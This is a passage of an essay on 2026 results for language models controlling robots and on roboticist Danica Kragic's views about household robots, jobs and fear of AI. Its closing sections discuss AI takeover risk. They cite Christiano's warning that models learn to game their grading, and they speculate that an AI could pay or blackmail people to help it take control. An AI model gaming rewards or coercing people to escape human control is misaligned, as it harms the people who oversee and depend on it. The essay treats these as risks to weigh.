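Researchers have also begun to let general-purpose language models control robots directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and objects. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

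GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

The test measures whether a model can work out what to do, write code to control an unfamiliar body and learn from a little practice. It can't show how the same model would do with a physical robot, where parts wear out and friction varies. Poor simulation of contact and cloth also makes the failures harder to interpret, since real laundry might be easier or harder for a robot than simulated laundry. Still, the results were good where reasoning matters most and poor with dishes and clothes, which is close to what one would expect from Kragic's account.

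### Language models on physical robots

Other results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the roadmap. Billard and colleagues had written that methods that excel at generating text could not be expected to transfer readily to controlling physical machines. About fifteen months later, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reported tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark. Without extra training for those tasks, the model succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials and ranked above all 40 public entries, many of which were built for robots. GPT-5.5, an older model, had a success rate of 0.88%.

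Goldberg's calculation does not account for this kind of progress because it assumes that robots must learn movement from robot data. A language model can instead apply what it has learned about geometry and programming. Goldberg has become interested in the idea. He told Scallan that one of his students had gone back to having language models write code for robots, and he described this as something new and relevant to his search for a way to unite the two camps.

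The next model did better on physical robots too. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also made some progress with soft materials, tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

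Fine control is still a weakness. GPT-6 Astra did well on RoboDojo tasks that depended on understanding what was wanted, but poorly on those that required precision, quick reactions or close coordination of two arms. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers when it controlled them directly. Sharing control with a trained robot model worked better in some tests and used about 45% fewer tokens. This gives some support to the roadmap's preference for combining methods, although the Galbot team combined two learned systems rather than learning with classical control.

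Language models are also slow. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time between movements, Williams reported, and it was too large to run on board a robot. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed about one in ten of a set of especially hard tasks for physical robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing.

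Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, calculated that if progress continued at the pace of the previous three months, the same tasks would take about three minutes and cost $12 one year later. The best model would then complete about nine in ten of them. But much of the recent gain came from two models released within eight days of each other, which is little to base a year's forecast on. At the average pace of the previous two years, the best model would complete only about a quarter of the tasks by November 2027.

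## What the limits of robots say about hopes and fears for AI

Unlike forecasters such as Playground, Kragic never said in her interviews between 2013 and 2026 when robots would gain particular abilities, although her hopes for them hardly changed in that time.

### The household robot

In February 2013, Kragic told David Callahan in an interview for KTH that "a completely different kind of society is on the way." The European Union had just approved funding for the Human Brain Project, in which 87 universities were to simulate the brain on a supercomputer. Kragic expected housekeeping to be one of the most popular uses for robots and thought they might also drive buses and work in restaurants. But Callahan paraphrased her as saying that household robots were still a long way off. He wrote that they would have to do several things at once and behave in ways people found acceptable, and that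 they might need simulated emotions. Kragic had been working on grasping for more than a decade by then, yet these obstacles had little to do with hands, so the list may reflect Callahan's interests as much as hers.

Two years later she told the IEEE History Center that getting robots into care work had been harder than her group expected, partly because people say they want a human to look after them. She thought they had misunderstood the aim, which was for robots to fetch medicine and carry food so that nurses could spend more time with patients. She also expected younger people, who have grown up with gadgets, to be more comfortable with robots. With more old people and fewer children, she said, there would be too few human carers anyway.

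Kragic's remark about changing a teenager's nappies comes from the undated Yachts Croatia interview. The interviewer wrote in the introduction that she had won her 2021 TechSverige award at the end of the previous year, and Kragic was looking forward to the coming summer, so the interview dates from the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Kragic compared a carer's job with skippering a boat. A skipper already relies on satellite positioning, cameras and software, so a computer can already use much of the information. A carer has to lift and turn a heavy, soft body that may move at any moment, without hurting the person. Kragic said a robot carer would need intelligence in both its decisions and its physical actions. She added that people who can't use a hand will use an elbow, but that they need to know their own bodies well to do so.

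By this measure, robots were still far from ready in late 2026. Their best results were with towels, metal brackets and kitchen objects, and a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. But a robot could be useful long before it passed Kragic's test. She told SKF Evolution that she would like one to take her son by the hand and check that he was all right when she couldn't be there. The KTH home-care project she helps lead also has limited aims.

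In May 2026 Kragic still expected robots to free people's time. She told KTH that when robots at home or at work can do heavy or repetitive tasks around the clock, "we will be able to devote ourselves to ...". She planned to sew more of her own clothes. Four years earlier she had told Yachts Croatia that she would rather sew and let a robot do everything else around the house.

Kragic has kept the goal but set no date for reaching it. Her position is more cautious than predicting a humanoid in every home within five to ten years, and it fits the uneven results so far. But it is also much harder to prove wrong, and it offers little help to someone deciding today whether to train as a care worker, or estimating how many care workers a town will need in 2035.

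### Work and free time

In her 2015 oral history, Kragic considered the effect of robots on jobs more important than the debate about AI taking over. She worried that factory workers with useful skills but little formal education might be hard to retrain. She raised the idea of taxing companies on how much they produce instead of how many people they employ. The state would then collect the same amount whether a person or a robot did the work. It could spend the money on education or on making shorter working days possible, perhaps of four hours.

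She has also said repeatedly that robots should work with people, not replace them. Around 2017 she told IEEE Spectrum that she would love to see robots change hospital beds and help patients get up, so nurses could do the work they had trained for. She imagined robots helping teachers by adapting to each pupil.

Automation has since come in a different order than these examples suggest. When KTH appealed for money for Kragic's laboratory in April 2025, AI was already widely used for office work, while robots that could change a hospital bed were still a research goal. People who write for a living therefore had to deal with capable AI before hospital porters did. People who hope AI will soon take over housework or relieve overworked carers will probably have to wait longer than the progress of chatbots suggests.

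Kragic's tax idea doesn't depend on this order, because a tax on output would apply equally to work done by software. But she raised it as a subject for discussion and did not explain how it would work. If one country tried it alone, companies might move their production elsewhere.

### Why people fear AI

Yachts Croatia also asked Kragic why people are afraid of AI. She answered that people value their freedom and feel that more intelligent machines would beat them at everything. She said the brain also reacts with caution or fear to anything unfamiliar, which has helped the species survive. Science fiction, where by her estimate robots are the villains more than 90% of the time, adds to the fear. Nobody has yet shown whether living with robots is good or bad for people, so people assume the worst until convinced otherwise.

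About ten years earlier, Kragic had herself advised the makers of *Äkta människor*, a Swedish television series about a society in which robots look exactly like people. She said in the oral history that what interested her about it was how quickly people accept something that shocked them at first, once they see that it improves their lives.

Her explanation is plausible for people who know AI mainly from films, but less so for researchers who have spent their careers building AI systems and still fear them. Even where it is right, it doesn't show that the fears are wrong, since someone can fear a real danger for a bad reason.

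Kragic takes some fears about AI seriously. In the 2026 interview, she said a malevolent state could use robots to spy on people and spread false news, which could make people afraid. She also warned that large laboratories and financial interests could lead to unforeseen consequences that "may cause great harm". Robots that learn from people might copy their inconsistency. She wants regulation for these reasons, though according to the interviewer, she stressed that politicians are struggling to keep up with the technology.

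Her emphasis has changed since about 2018, when she suggested to SKF Evolution that users of AI might need a certificate, as drivers need a licence. She asked who would be responsible if someone hacked a robot lawnmower and drove it over a neighbour's cat. A certificate might make the lawnmower's owner more careful, but it wouldn't stop a large laboratory from releasing a dangerous system.

### Human control and clumsy hands

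Kragic's published remarks don't show that she doubts a robot takeover because she knows how clumsy robots are. When Callahan asked about robots turning on people in 2013, she called it "the ultimate science fiction scenario" and said it was worth placing some constraints on robots, such as the writer Isaac Asimov's rules, which forbid a robot to harm people. But she added that people break their own rules and "the same can happen with machines". She thought a human rebellion against robots was far more likely.

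In 2026 she gave a different reason. Humans are steering the technology's development, in the interviewer's paraphrase, and robots are a tool like a phone, a car or a bicycle. She did not mention robots' weak hands either time. In 2013 she asked what would stop people from building a human once they could build a brain, which suggests she did not see the body as a permanent barrier.

Others do argue that the risk is low because robots are weak. *'Dræberrobotter' får verden til at gispe* (2026), an article in the Danish daily Politiken, contrasts doomsday warnings from researchers and technology executives with a visit to Danni, a humanoid robot in Lyngby that was learning to put things on shelves. According to the headline, the alarm about killer robots is hard to understand once you have met Danni.

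This argument works only if AI needs robots to do serious harm. It is reasonable for harms that require a skilful body, since a humanoid that struggles with shelves would make a poor soldier or burglar. But the harms Kragic mentions need very little dexterity. A robot can spy on a family with a camera, a microphone and an internet connection, and a program can spread false news without a robot.

Daniela Rus, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a broader reason for calm in the Financial Times. She wrote that fears of an AI apocalypse were "hugely inflated" because AI came nowhere close to people in perception, reasoning or communication (Rus, 2018). That was a fair description in 2018, but it no longer is for reasoning and communication, so her argument has weakened much more than the one about hands.

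### Danger without a body

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

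Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano's concern begins with how companies train AI, as Field (2026) explained in *'Sock puppets'*. Training rewards a model for high scores, which are only a rough measure of whether it has helped anyone, and models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Neither warning depends on robots. Christiano's 10% is a personal judgement, though, and no one can check it the way an engineer can count failed grasps.

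Both warnings are still hard to reconcile with Kragic's view that humans are in control. Her comparison with cars and bicycles is weakest here, since a bicycle doesn't carry out steps that its owner never chose. Humans may well steer the development of AI in general, by deciding what to fund and permit, and still fail to control a particular system once it is running. Christiano's warning is about controlling a running system, which Kragic's published remarks don't address.

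Like Kragic, Christiano thinks people can still influence what happens, since he wants AI laboratories to stop their work on algorithms "right now", as Constantin reported. Kragic wants regulation, but in 2022 she expected that banning the development of AI would be very difficult.

### What AI still needs people for

Roboticists have their own reasons to doubt a takeover. In *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* (2018), Norbert Krüger and Ole Dolriis of the University of Southern Denmark compared dramatic predictions about robots with earlier promises of flying cars and fusion power. They were writing about robots, but the physical world also limits what software can do, and this is the best reply to Christiano.

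AI runs on computers in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People dig up the raw materials, run the chip factories and replace the hardware when it fails. Robots still struggle with cables and unfamiliar objects, and their hands break, which suggests they can't yet do most of this work. An AI system that got rid of people in the next few years would soon lose the machines it runs on. As long as AI needs people for this work, they can also refuse to do it or switch off the power.

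The reply is a reason to think machines are less likely to kill everyone and carry on alone in the near future. It is a weaker reason to doubt a takeover as Christiano defines it, because people could go on working while AI systems made the decisions. A technician who gets a work order and a salary may not know or care whether a person wrote the order. An AI system could also pay or blackmail people to help it. People can only refuse if they realise what is happening and enough of them act together.

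The protection also shrinks as robots improve. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their success rate on physical robots over two months in 2026, though the rate is still far too low to run a factory. How long AI will need people for physical work depends on how soon researchers solve the problems Kragic has worked on since 1997, so a specialist in grasping can say more about it than most people who write about AI risk. Whether anyone can control the software in the meantime is a separate question.
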